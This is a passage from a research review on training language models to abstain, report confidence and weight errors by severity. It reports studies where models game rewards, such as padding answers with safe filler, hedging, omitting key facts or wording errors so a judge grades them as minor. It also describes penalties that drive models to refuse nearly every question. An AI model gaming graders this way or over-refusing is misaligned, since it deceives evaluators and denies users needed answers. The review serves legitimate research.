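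This may be because the training questions rewarded the model for recognizing hard math or missing evidence, not for recognizing when it had never learned a fact. A question about a rarely prescribed drug is more like the SimpleQA questions.

### Training the model or checking its answers

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

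The reinforcement learning used 504 questions from TriviaQA and thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the models were tested at 0.65 and 0.85. At threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. In a control condition, the prompt stated the same thresholds but the reward was always calculated with 0.75. If training had taught the model to use the stated threshold, it should have outperformed this control.

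Its average score was 0.036 points per question higher than the control's, but the 99 percent interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the control did better in one of the three runs. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about 2 percentage points in both conditions. Training did make the model more cautious overall, reducing coverage from 79 percent to 28 percent, and the average score rose from −0.14 to 0.01.

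Group normalization can't explain the weak response to the threshold, because Terven and colleagues had turned it off. However, their reward is the same as RLEC's with b = 1, and at that setting the 4-billion-parameter model also failed to distinguish its targets. They point out that changing the threshold doesn't affect the advantages in a group where every response is an answer. Their training was also much shorter than RLEC's, so the experiment doesn't contradict RLEC's success.

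The separate component, an answer selector, worked better. They had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained a copy of the model to predict whether each answer was right. They corrected the copy's probabilities using another 500 questions and released an answer only if its corrected probability was above the threshold. The baseline filter asked the original model whether its answer was true and corrected the resulting probability in the same way.

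| | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open, original filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open, trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA the selector answered more questions and made fewer errors. The largest difference was at the 0.85 threshold, where the original filter released answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions. The selector released answers to about 21 percent of them, and 11 percent of those answers were wrong. Training the three selectors took under 2 hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

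The selector did not transfer well. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, it still scored below always abstaining. The grading may account for some of that loss because it required an exact match with a reference answer. A human reviewer checked a sample of responses, working from labels ChatGPT proposed, and judged that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were right. With the corrected labels, the selector scored −0.004 on NQ-Open, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

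### How a penalty can silence a model

In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, proved that training with an error penalty can drive a model toward refusing every question, including those it would answer correctly. The proof covers a simplified model of the decision to answer, and three conditions have to hold:

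- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the average probability of being right is below t.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.
- All the questions share one adjustable tendency to answer, and the confidence signal that separates them has a limited range.

Suppose 80 percent of the training questions are hard and λ is large. The model loses points on the hard questions, so training lowers its shared tendency to answer, and it answers fewer of the easy questions too. If the tendency to answer were independent for each question, the model would learn to answer exactly when p is above t.

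Developers usually add an anchor to stop a model from drifting too far. It is a penalty on the difference between the new model's probabilities and the original model's, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. Let a be the probability of answering, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ the original log-odds and β the strength of the anchor. The reward pushes v by

a(1 − a)[(1 + λ)p − λ],

and the anchor pulls it back by

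β a(1 − a)(v − v₀).

Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model's answer rate falls toward zero, the pull from the anchor and from any reward for answering easy questions fades. In practice, a model that almost never answers gets almost no feedback showing that an answer would have been right.

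The anchor also only weakly discourages silence. For a model that originally answered 88 percent of questions, refusing everything has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a typical β of 0.01, that subtracts 0.02 points per question. Answering everything loses 2.3 points per question if λ = 4.5 and 40 percent of the answers are right. Che and colleagues show that measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would prevent total silence, because the penalty would grow without limit as the model stopped answering.

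A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward starts out negative and rises toward zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. In theory, the model can slowly learn to separate the easy questions from the hard ones and start answering again, but this may take far longer than any realistic training run.

Group normalization adds a different error once the model rarely answers. When seven of eight responses abstain, the one answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. Training then favors answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the threshold moves from t to 1/2. With λ = 4.5, t is 0.82, so the model should abstain on a question it has a 60 percent chance of getting right, but these updates push it to answer. TruthRL avoids this problem because its penalty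 of 1 already puts the threshold at 1/2.

### Watching the collapse happen

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and PopQA questions and λ = 4.5. They built the training mixture to meet their first condition. Hard questions made up 80 percent of the mixture, and the model could answer 15 to 35 percent of them correctly. It could answer at least 90 percent of the easy questions correctly. They used an algorithm without group normalization so that normalization couldn't cause a collapse.

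The 1.5-billion-parameter model started out almost certain to answer a typical easy question. After ten training steps, the median probability of answering was below 1 percent in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002 percent. When forced to answer the same questions, the model still got about 95 percent right, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control that removed the reward from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones. By the end, the push from the reward on a fixed set of questions was zero and the anchor's pull was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

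The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01 percent for about 6,000 steps. It then partly recovered before step 8,000, and its average probability of answering the easy questions was 65 percent at the end. This was a single run, so it gives little idea of how often or how quickly larger models recover.

The Reinforced Hesitation puzzles fit the theory fairly well. A model that answered everything got about 84 percent of them right, just above the threshold for λ = 5 and below the thresholds of 91 and 95 percent for λ = 10 and λ = 20. The model stopped answering easy puzzles only under those two higher penalties, temporarily at λ = 10 and permanently at λ = 20.

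Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a collapse with a much smaller incentive to abstain. They trained a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers, and gave it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. The threshold was therefore 0.05, but the agent refused 99.9 percent of questions after training. When trained without the 0.05 points for abstaining, it answered 49 percent of questions correctly.

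Group normalization probably made this worse. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, it gives a 0.05-point difference in reward the same advantage as a 1-point difference. An agent that first learned from examples of good searches was more stable, and refused 24 percent of questions even when abstaining earned 0.2 points.

Their remedy sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question, making it lower for questions an earlier version of the agent often got right. In the more stable setting, this raised the agent's accuracy on the questions it answered from 56 to 66 percent, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55 to 53 percent.

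*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each question's difficulty during training, using the other responses in the group. It also increases the penalty for an error when the model gave its words a high probability. Both methods help a model learn what it doesn't know, but neither reward depends on the stakes. If the model gets a dose question and a film question right equally often, it earns the same reward for abstaining on either.

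### Rewarding an honest confidence report

Che and colleagues recommend not letting the model abstain during training. It must answer every question and report its confidence, and a proper scoring rule rewards accurate reports. The developer applies the confidence threshold only when people use the model. The model therefore gets a training signal about every question, including those that a strict threshold would later make it decline.

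A proper score alone isn't enough, since a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a right answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². It therefore always gains by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right. The table compares this with two alternatives, assuming an honest report each time.

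| Probability of being right, p | Brier score alone | Right answer plus Brier | Right answer plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer beats an honest attempt with a 70 percent chance of being right. With the log score, it still beats an attempt with a 50 percent chance, even though right answers earn a point. Damani and colleagues show that the log score has this problem because it is unbounded, and that other bounded proper scores can replace the Brier score. Che and colleagues add that the reward for a right answer should be somewhat larger than 1. At exactly 1, a model that is always wrong and says so gains nothing from a slight improvement, because its expected reward is p², where p is its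 chance of being right, and p² is flat at zero.

Wu and colleagues derived the same RLCR reward in a different way after their experiment with random thresholds failed. They applied every possible threshold to the reported confidence and averaged the resulting rewards. If every threshold is equally common, as in the Brier score, this average equals the RLCR reward. Training on reported confidence therefore prepares the model for all thresholds at once, without stating any of them. They also derived a version that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 and resembles a bounded log score.

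RLCR works well on questions like those in the training set. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with some of the documents missing. Ordinary training for correctness left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, and RLCR reduced it to 3 points. Accuracy was about the same, at 63 percent with ordinary training and 62 percent with RLCR. On math problems, RLCR cut the gap from 26 to 10 points.

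On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model still had an average gap of 21 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. That is much smaller than the 46 points after ordinary training, but a reported confidence of 90 percent is still not a reliable sign of 90 percent accuracy on a new kind of question. Wu and colleagues found more encouraging transfer in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on math. Its calibration on SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the RLCR reward to include the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

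Che and colleagues tested their version on the mixture of questions that had made the other models stop answering. The share of easy questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98 percent in a single run. They used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so their experiments don't test whether confidence written out in words would work as well.

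### Direct abstention or confidence reports?

Neither method is clearly better in direct comparisons. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their fixed-penalty models scored higher on competition math than a model trained with an RLCR-style reward, especially at high penalties. But they trained a separate model for each penalty and used a single RLCR-style model for all of them.

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR using one model for each method. For RLCR, they applied the target to the model's reported confidence. They averaged the scores over targets t from 0 to 0.9, giving 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The shortfall in the table is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions fell below the target.

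| Model size | Method | Average score | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | RLEC | 0.214 | 0.013 |
| 4 billion | RLCR | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 0.261 | 0.001 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 0.236 | 0.025 |

The smaller RLCR model's shortfall is probably large because the measure counts accuracy as zero at any target where a model answers nothing. A model that meets the other nine targets but answers nothing at 0.9 gets a shortfall of 0.9/10, which is exactly the 0.090 in the table. The smaller RLCR model got this shortfall even on easy school math, where it was right 93 percent of the time, so it seems never to have reported a confidence of 0.9. This underconfidence makes the model less useful, but it isn't the dangerous kind of error.

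When the two larger models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. RLEC could be more selective because the RLCR model only reported confidences to one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9. If a model reports 0.9 both for an answer that is 91 percent likely to be correct and for one that is 99 percent likely, no threshold can separate them. An answer selector or a component that reads the model's internal activity can give finer probabilities.

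Confidence reports seem a better starting point than direct training for weighting errors by their stakes, because the developer can change the threshold for each user without retraining. The developer can also check the reported probabilities against the truth and correct them, whereas an "I don't know" doesn't show whether the model misjudged its chance of being right or misapplied the threshold. The main advantage of direct training is that the model needs no separate step to decide whether to answer. RLEC keeps this advantage and lets the user change the threshold, so it may become the better option if researchers can make it work on obscure facts.

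### Thresholds above 0.9

RLEC's training and main tests stop at a target of 0.9, where the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one. One extra test on competition math goes up to 0.95. If a wrong dose is 99 or 999 times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold is 0.99 or 0.999. The other experiments don't show whether training works at thresholds that high. Terven and colleagues also trained with thresholds up to 0.9, and the largest penalty that Mohamadi and colleagues tried on the puzzles, λ = 20, made the model useless.

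Such thresholds are also hard to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of a model's answers are right, a developer needs about 300 answers with no errors, and about 3,000 for 99.9 percent. If the model answers only one question in ten, the developer needs ten times as many questions as answers. On NQ-Open, the answer selector released only about 21 answers at a threshold of 0.85, and about a third of them counted as wrong. Grading would have to be far more accurate than the exact matching in that experiment, because misgrading even one answer in a hundred would hide the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent.

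## Training experiments: severity weights on single claims and how they are gamed

In the training experiments so far, each question had one answer, which the model could give or withhold. A chatbot's reply about treating a fever makes many claims, and a developer can weight each false one separately. Researchers have tried this in translation, image captioning and medicine. Only the captioning study isolated the effect of the weights. With heavier weights on false claims, its model made fewer of them but also left more out. None of these studies weighted errors by the harm they could do.

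### Weights on words in translation

Reviewers of machine translation already graded errors as minor, major or critical. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned such grades into training rewards. They used xCOMET, a model that marks the errors in a translation and grades each one. Each word received the reward for its grade, so training could act on the faulty words instead of the whole sentence.

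They compared five sets of rewards on English-to-French translation. The last column gives the score from COMET-22, a program that estimates translation quality. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 86.01.

| Rewards | Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grades | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard scale | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
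| Standard scale, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Researchers' scale | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Researchers' scale, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the researchers' own scale improved on the starting score. Ramos and colleagues credit its gradual steps, but the experiment can't show that grading by severity helped, because the five sets of weights also differ in sign and size. On their scale, a word in a critical error scores 7 points less than a correct word, and one in a minor error scores 4 points less. The standard scale separates the grades far more sharply, since it penalizes a critical error 25 times as much as a minor one, and it did about as well as using no grades.

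The sign of the rewards may matter more. On the winning scale, even a wrong word adds a point, so cutting a translation short lowers its total. No word adds points on the standard scale, so an empty translation would get the highest possible total.

Two professional translators also rated 200 translations and scored the model trained on word-level rewards about the same as one trained on a single score per sentence. On a newer test that included longer texts, the word-level rewards did better by 2.3 points out of 100. Neither comparison included a version without severity grades.

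A translator has to cover the source text, but in more open tasks the model also decides what to mention, which makes weights on single errors easier to game.

### Weights on claims in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (May 2026) trains a model to write long image captions. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. It then grades the errors in both captions, giving a false claim a severity of 3, a missing or incomplete detail 2, and a fault of style 1.

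These grades depend on the type of error, not its consequences. If one caption misreads the dose on a photographed medicine bottle and another gets the color of an awning wrong, both errors get a 3.

Let D be the number of differences, E the total weight of the errors in the model's caption, E_ref the same total for the reference caption, and w_max the largest weight. The main version of the reward is

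R = 1/2 − (E − E_ref) / (2 w_max D).

The standard weights are 1 for style, 1.25 for omissions and 1.6 for false claims. In an example where the judge finds five differences, the model's caption has a false claim and an omission, for a total of 2.85, and the reference caption has one omission, for a total of 1.25. The totals differ by 1.6, so the reward is 0.5 − 1.6/16 = 0.4. A second version ignores the reference caption's errors and uses 1 − E/(w_max D), where E is the model's total, w_max is the largest weight and D is the number of differences. It gives 0.64 in this example.

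The researchers trained the main version with three sets of weights, keeping everything else the same, and tested the results on 160 images with captions written by people.

| Weights for style, omission, falsehood | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

This is the clearest evidence that severity weights change what a model does. From the first row to the last, false claims per caption fell by 0.86 on average and missing facts rose by 0.43, so the model left out one more fact for every two false claims it avoided.

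The weights imply a confidence threshold that helps explain the trade. Suppose the reference caption mentions a detail that the model is unsure about. Leaving it out adds 1.25 to E, and getting it wrong adds 1.6. If the model has probability p of being right, it should state the detail when 1.6(1 − p) is less than 1.25, or when p is above about 0.22. The strongest weights raise this threshold to 0.25. With equal weights the threshold is zero, because a wrong guess adds as much to E as an omission, and the guess might be right. Even 0.25 is far below the confidence anyone would want before a model states a drug dose.

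### Weights by salience in medical answers

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), from February 2026, describes a medical language model whose training included a reward for factual accuracy. One program splits an answer into single claims, and another searches medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The system merges claims that say the same thing and gives each remaining claim a weight w. The reward is

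R_fact = −(total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims).

The weight measures a claim's salience, defined as how closely it resembles the most similar sentence in the answer. The Baichuan team intended this to penalize errors in the main diagnosis more than errors in side remarks. But a claim that fills a whole sentence probably resembles it closely, so it probably gets a larger weight than a dose mentioned in a long sentence about something else, however dangerous the dose is.

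The team adds this penalty to R_task, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer meets a list of medical criteria:

R = R_task + g × R_fact.

The factor g rises from almost 0 when R_task is 0.75 to almost 1 when it is 0.95. This is meant to let the model learn to give good answers before training it to avoid false claims.

The final model's share of refuted claims was 2.45 percent with the factual reward and 4.68 percent without it. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was 65.1 with the reward and 66.2 without it. After probing what the model had learned, the researchers concluded that the training had mainly stopped it from making claims that contradicted its own knowledge.

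These results don't show the effect of the weights alone. A second experiment compared the full method with a plain penalty on the share of false claims. The plain penalty reduced errors about as much but badly damaged the quality of the answers. The full method adds not only the weights but also the merging of similar claims and the factor g. The factor g alone could explain why the full method avoided this damage, since it removes the penalty from weaker answers.

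### When the model chooses its claims

Proper scoring rules guarantee honest reports only about a given claim, so a model that writes its own answer can still raise its score by choosing easier claims. It can do the same under error penalties.

Suppose a developer sets λ = 9 for claims about doses and λ = 1 for trivia, and a user asks about paracetamol. The model could make any of these claims:

| Claim | Probability of being right | λ | Expected score |
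|---|---|---|---|
| The exact daily limit | 0.90 | 9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 |
| The year the drug first went on sale | 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 |
| "The limit is a few grams a day" | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9 |

If the model has room for only one of the first two claims, it scores higher by giving the year, even though it is more confident about the limit and the user needs the limit more. Even with room for both, only the year raises its score. The vague version of the limit scores highest.

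If a model declines to answer a single question, the user knows to look elsewhere. In a long answer about paracetamol, the model can leave out the dose limit without saying so, and the user may not notice that the most important number is missing.

### Vague wording

A model can avoid being wrong by saying less in each claim. It can replace a number with a range, add "possibly", or offer two alternatives. The captioning researchers told their judge to count such hedging as an error when the image is clear, but the model still hedged. They therefore added a penalty that multiplies the reward by

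exp(−0.1 × excess),

where the excess is the number of hedging phrases beyond one per 90 words. A computer program counts the phrases from a fixed list, which includes "might be", "roughly" and "hard to tell". Five too many cut the reward by 39 percent.

The penalty reduced hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, close to the most the model could use without being penalized. False claims fell only from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

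A fixed list of phrases penalizes honest doubt as well as evasion. "Probably" is on the list, so a chatbot that was 70 percent sure of a dose would lose points for admitting its doubt. The judge's instructions have a similar problem because they allow hedging only when the image is unclear, and a model may be unsure about a clear image, just as it may be unsure about a dose that any pharmacist knows. The list also misses vagueness that uses none of its phrases, such as "several chairs" for five chairs, so the judge has to catch those cases.

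A developer could instead let the model attach a probability to each claim and score those probabilities with a proper scoring rule. This would remove the penalty for honest doubt, but the model could still make vaguer claims because they are easier to get right.

### Padding with safe facts

If a reward depends on the share of claims that are true, a model can raise the reward by adding true claims that nobody needs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) saw this in early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

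Their reward for an answer with T claims, F of them supported by a web search, is

F/(T + 1) + a log(1 + F) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The second term discourages very short answers, and the third is meant to discourage irrelevant ones. a and b set how much each term counts. An answer with six true claims and two false ones gets 6/9, or 0.67, from the first term. Adding ten true facts about immigration law raises this to 16/19, or 0.84, without correcting either error. The second term rises too, so only the third, the judge's preference, can discourage padding.

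*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) tested this reward and four other methods for making models more factual. It found that the average reward rose with the number of filler claims, which are true but don't address the question. The judge's preference contributed too little to outweigh the filler.

This shows that the reward favors padding, but not that training on the reward caused the padding. The models that wrote long answers put filler in 36 to 46 percent of their biographies, and the model trained on this reward was at the bottom of that range. The untrained model padded its answers too. Amatya and colleagues trained for only a tenth as long as the original researchers did, so longer training might have led to more exploitation. None of the five methods used severity weights.

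A developer can try to remove irrelevant claims before calculating the reward. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to do this, the share of supported claims in long answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a broader set of questions. But two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and where they agreed, 99 percent of the claims the filter kept were relevant, while only 55 percent of those it removed were irrelevant. A model trained with this filter would often lose credit for relevant facts.

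The Baichuan team relied on weights in the denominator to prevent padding. Merging similar claims stops a model from earning credit for the same fact in different words, but the salience weights probably do little against padding with new facts. They compare each claim with every sentence in the answer, including the padding itself, so an irrelevant fact with its own sentence should get a large weight.

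Weights based on stakes would resist padding better. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the only false one is a dose with a weight of 9. If the other nine each have a weight of 1, the penalty is 9/18, or 0.5. Adding ten trivial facts lowers it to 9/28, or 0.32, if each has a weight of 1, but only to 9/19, or 0.47, if each has a weight of 0.1. The model could still dilute the penalty with true high-stakes claims, such as a reminder to call an ambulance if someone stops breathing, so a long answer full of obvious warnings might score well despite a wrong dose.

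Adding up the claims' scores instead of dividing by their total weight prevents this dilution. A wrong dose then lowers the score by 9 points, however long the answer is. But each safe trivial claim adds almost a full point, so training rewards the model for writing more of them.

### Leaving out the dangerous topic

A model can also avoid penalties by leaving things out. In the captioning experiments, this happened when the judge gave each caption a single score out of ten. The model learned to write short, cautious captions that made fewer false claims but left out more facts. On a separate test of how well captions report the number of objects, its score fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge saw no reference caption. The main version of *ClaimDiff-RL* raised the score to 49.8. But this comparison changes the whole method of judging, so it is weak evidence about the effect of severity weights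 in particular.

Amatya and colleagues found an even stronger case. One of their five models, trained with a method called FAITH, averaged 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. The FAITH model had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, but by far the lowest score once the researchers counted how much information the answers contained.

These results show that models omit things when errors lose points and omissions don't. None of the experiments penalized some topics more heavily than others, so we can't conclude that a model will selectively omit claims about dangerous topics. A direct test would raise the penalty for dose errors alone and count how many answers still state the dose when the user needs it. The calculation with λ = 9 suggests that fewer answers would state it.

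To prevent omissions, a developer can give extra credit for needed content. In the paracetamol example, stating the exact limit scores higher than stating the year of sale if a right limit earns more than 1.44 points instead of 1. The extra credit also makes the model less careful, because it lowers the confidence threshold for stating the limit from 0.90 to 0.86. If a right limit earns 5 points, the threshold falls to 0.64. A penalty for harmful omission also lowers the threshold, as with the chatbot that loses points for not telling a parent how to help a choking child.

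*Baichuan-M3* gives such credit through R_task. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, positive for things the answer should contain and negative for things it should not. A rubric might give 10 points for the right dose limit and take away 10 for a dangerous one. A wrong answer then loses as much as a right one gains, which amounts to λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Because neither weight can exceed 10, the developer can raise λ only by reducing the credit for the right limit. The factual penalty doesn't help much, since g removes it from answers with a low R_task.

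Models can also game the criteria. The team found that the previous version of its model had learned to write long answers with defensive stock phrases and invented details. As it ran out of easy points, it added rarer clinical details and made more false claims. The earlier criteria depended only on the question, so the model could learn to predict them. The team therefore added criteria based on the model's recent answers, and medical experts check these criteria before they are used. The team drops each new criterion when the model stops violating it, which could allow the old behavior to return.

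Penalizing omissions also requires a way to detect them. When the captioning researchers removed the human reference captions, their judge found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80. If the reference caption and the model's caption both leave out a danger, the training reward includes no penalty for it.

### Exploiting the judge

A model could also keep making dangerous errors and learn to word them so that the judge grades them as minor. In captioning, it might present a false claim as an impression, because faults of style have the lowest weight. In a medical answer, it might put a doubtful dose in the middle of a long sentence to make it less prominent. Neither study shows a model doing this, and *ClaimDiff-RL* mentions exploitation of the judge only as a risk.

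Some evidence of exploitation comes from a simpler grader. FAITH's grader accepts any answer that appears inside the reference answer, so a single word is often enough. Amatya and colleagues think the model learned to answer in one word partly for this reason and partly because its training examples were very short.

The medical system has weaknesses that a model could exploit. To save time, it reuses the verdict on an earlier claim when a new claim is similar enough. The team warns that the system may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same, so an answer that gives the limit for paracetamol as 8,000 mg could get the stored verdict for 4,000 mg. Late in training, the system used stored verdicts for about 80 percent of its checks. The program that extracts claims also finds only about 73 percent of the claims that GPT-5 finds, so some claims go unchecked.

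If a model learns to exploit a judge, that judge's scores won't show it. The captioning researchers used Gemini 3 Pro both for training and for counting errors in the main test, so they also had GPT-5.2 count the false claims in the same captions. The two judges' counts had a correlation of 0.65 for the model before reinforcement learning and about 0.45 for both models trained with claim-level rewards. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors were subtler and harder to judge. But the correlation would also fall if the models had learned to make errors that Gemini overlooks.

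Testing with a different judge helps, although both judges may miss the same errors. The captioning researchers also recommend regular human checks, which are too slow to use for every answer during training.

### Hard gates for grave errors

A developer can make any grave error cancel the rest of the reward, instead of giving grave errors a large weight. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a hard gate to train models that research and forecast future events. A judge scores each stage of the research from 0 to 1, but the reward for that stage is −1 if the judge finds a fabricated fact or another critical fault, such as an invalid probability.

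A hard gate prevents a model from offsetting a fabrication with padding. The models forecast better after reinforcement learning, but the main comparisons don't include a version without the gate, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

If a developer applied the same gate to a chatbot's answers, the chatbot would probably leave out many useful claims. Suppose an answer would earn 0.80, and adding one more useful claim would raise the reward to 0.82. If the judge finds the claim to be fabricated, the reward falls to −1. Adding the claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of that finding is below 0.02/1.82, or about 1.1 percent. This is equivalent to an error penalty of about 90, with a confidence threshold of 0.989. The gate applies to film dates as well as doses unless the developer limits it to dangerous topics. After one fabrication, a second one carries no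 further penalty.

A gate also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with thirty true claims has a 26 percent chance of getting −1, compared with 5 percent for an answer with five. Even a model that is never wrong would therefore have an incentive to make fewer claims.

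## Rating studies: how severity is scored and whether raters agree

Weighting errors by severity requires grading them first. Studies find that people can put errors in a rough order of severity, and that language models do so less reliably. There is much less evidence about how many points each grade should carry, and changing the points can change which of two systems looks safer.

### What the scales grade

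The standard scale in the translation experiment by Ramos and colleagues assigns 1, 5 and 25 points to minor, major and critical errors. It comes from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a method for evaluating translations. Other fields define severity to suit their own purposes. Reiter describes clinical researchers who separate critical from non-critical errors in consultation notes, and a tourism study that grades errors by their impact on the business. A wrong check-in time could be a serious error on the tourism scale even though it would hardly hurt anyone.

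Some scales grade how a falsehood is worded. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models about details missing from images, such as the illegible number on an access card. GPT-4o mini then graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how confidently and specifically they described the missing detail. A confidently invented card number gets a high grade whether or not anyone would use it.

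HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, scores helpfulness and harm on one scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, like the criteria used to train Baichuan-M3. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible. Good advice can therefore offset a dangerous error. An answer that earns 18 of 20 possible points but loses 10 for a dangerous dose still scores 0.4.

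*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) comes closer to grading harm itself. Its benchmark, revised in 2026, uses 100 cases adapted from primary care doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Ratings of 9, 8 and 7 mean that leaving the action out could do severe, moderate and mild harm, respectively. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 mean that taking the action could do severe, moderate and mild harm, respectively.

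Following a system's advice could have done severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an urgent test. A penalty on false statements alone would miss most of these errors and might lead to more omissions, as in the captioning experiments.

All these scales grade the answer, but in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had people give each question a risk level r from 1 to 5. The overall score is the sum of r × M divided by the sum of r, where M is a question's hallucination score. Because r is an importance weight, a developer could also use it to weight probability reports without distorting them.

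### How far physicians agree

Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5 percent of the actions they rated appropriate or inappropriate. But the study counted three ratings as agreeing if they fell within a three-point range, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9, which stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, counted as agreement. The 95.5 percent figure mostly shows that the physicians agreed on whether to take an action. Their ratings were identical or nearly identical in 84 percent of cases, which is better evidence that they agreed on severity.

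Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of severe harm are noisy, so they count an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way, and otherwise lower its rating by one level. This rule keeps out false alarms but also downgrades some errors that are truly severe. If each physician independently recognizes a truly severe error 80 percent of the time, all three will recognize it only 51 percent of the time.

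*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. At least two physicians had judged whether each answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Most of the variation in judgments, 81.8 percent, was specific to the case. Differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent, and differences in how strict or lenient physicians were explained only 2.4 percent.

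Missing context raised the odds of disagreement to about two and a half times those for cases without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Giving raters more information about the patient might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in it.

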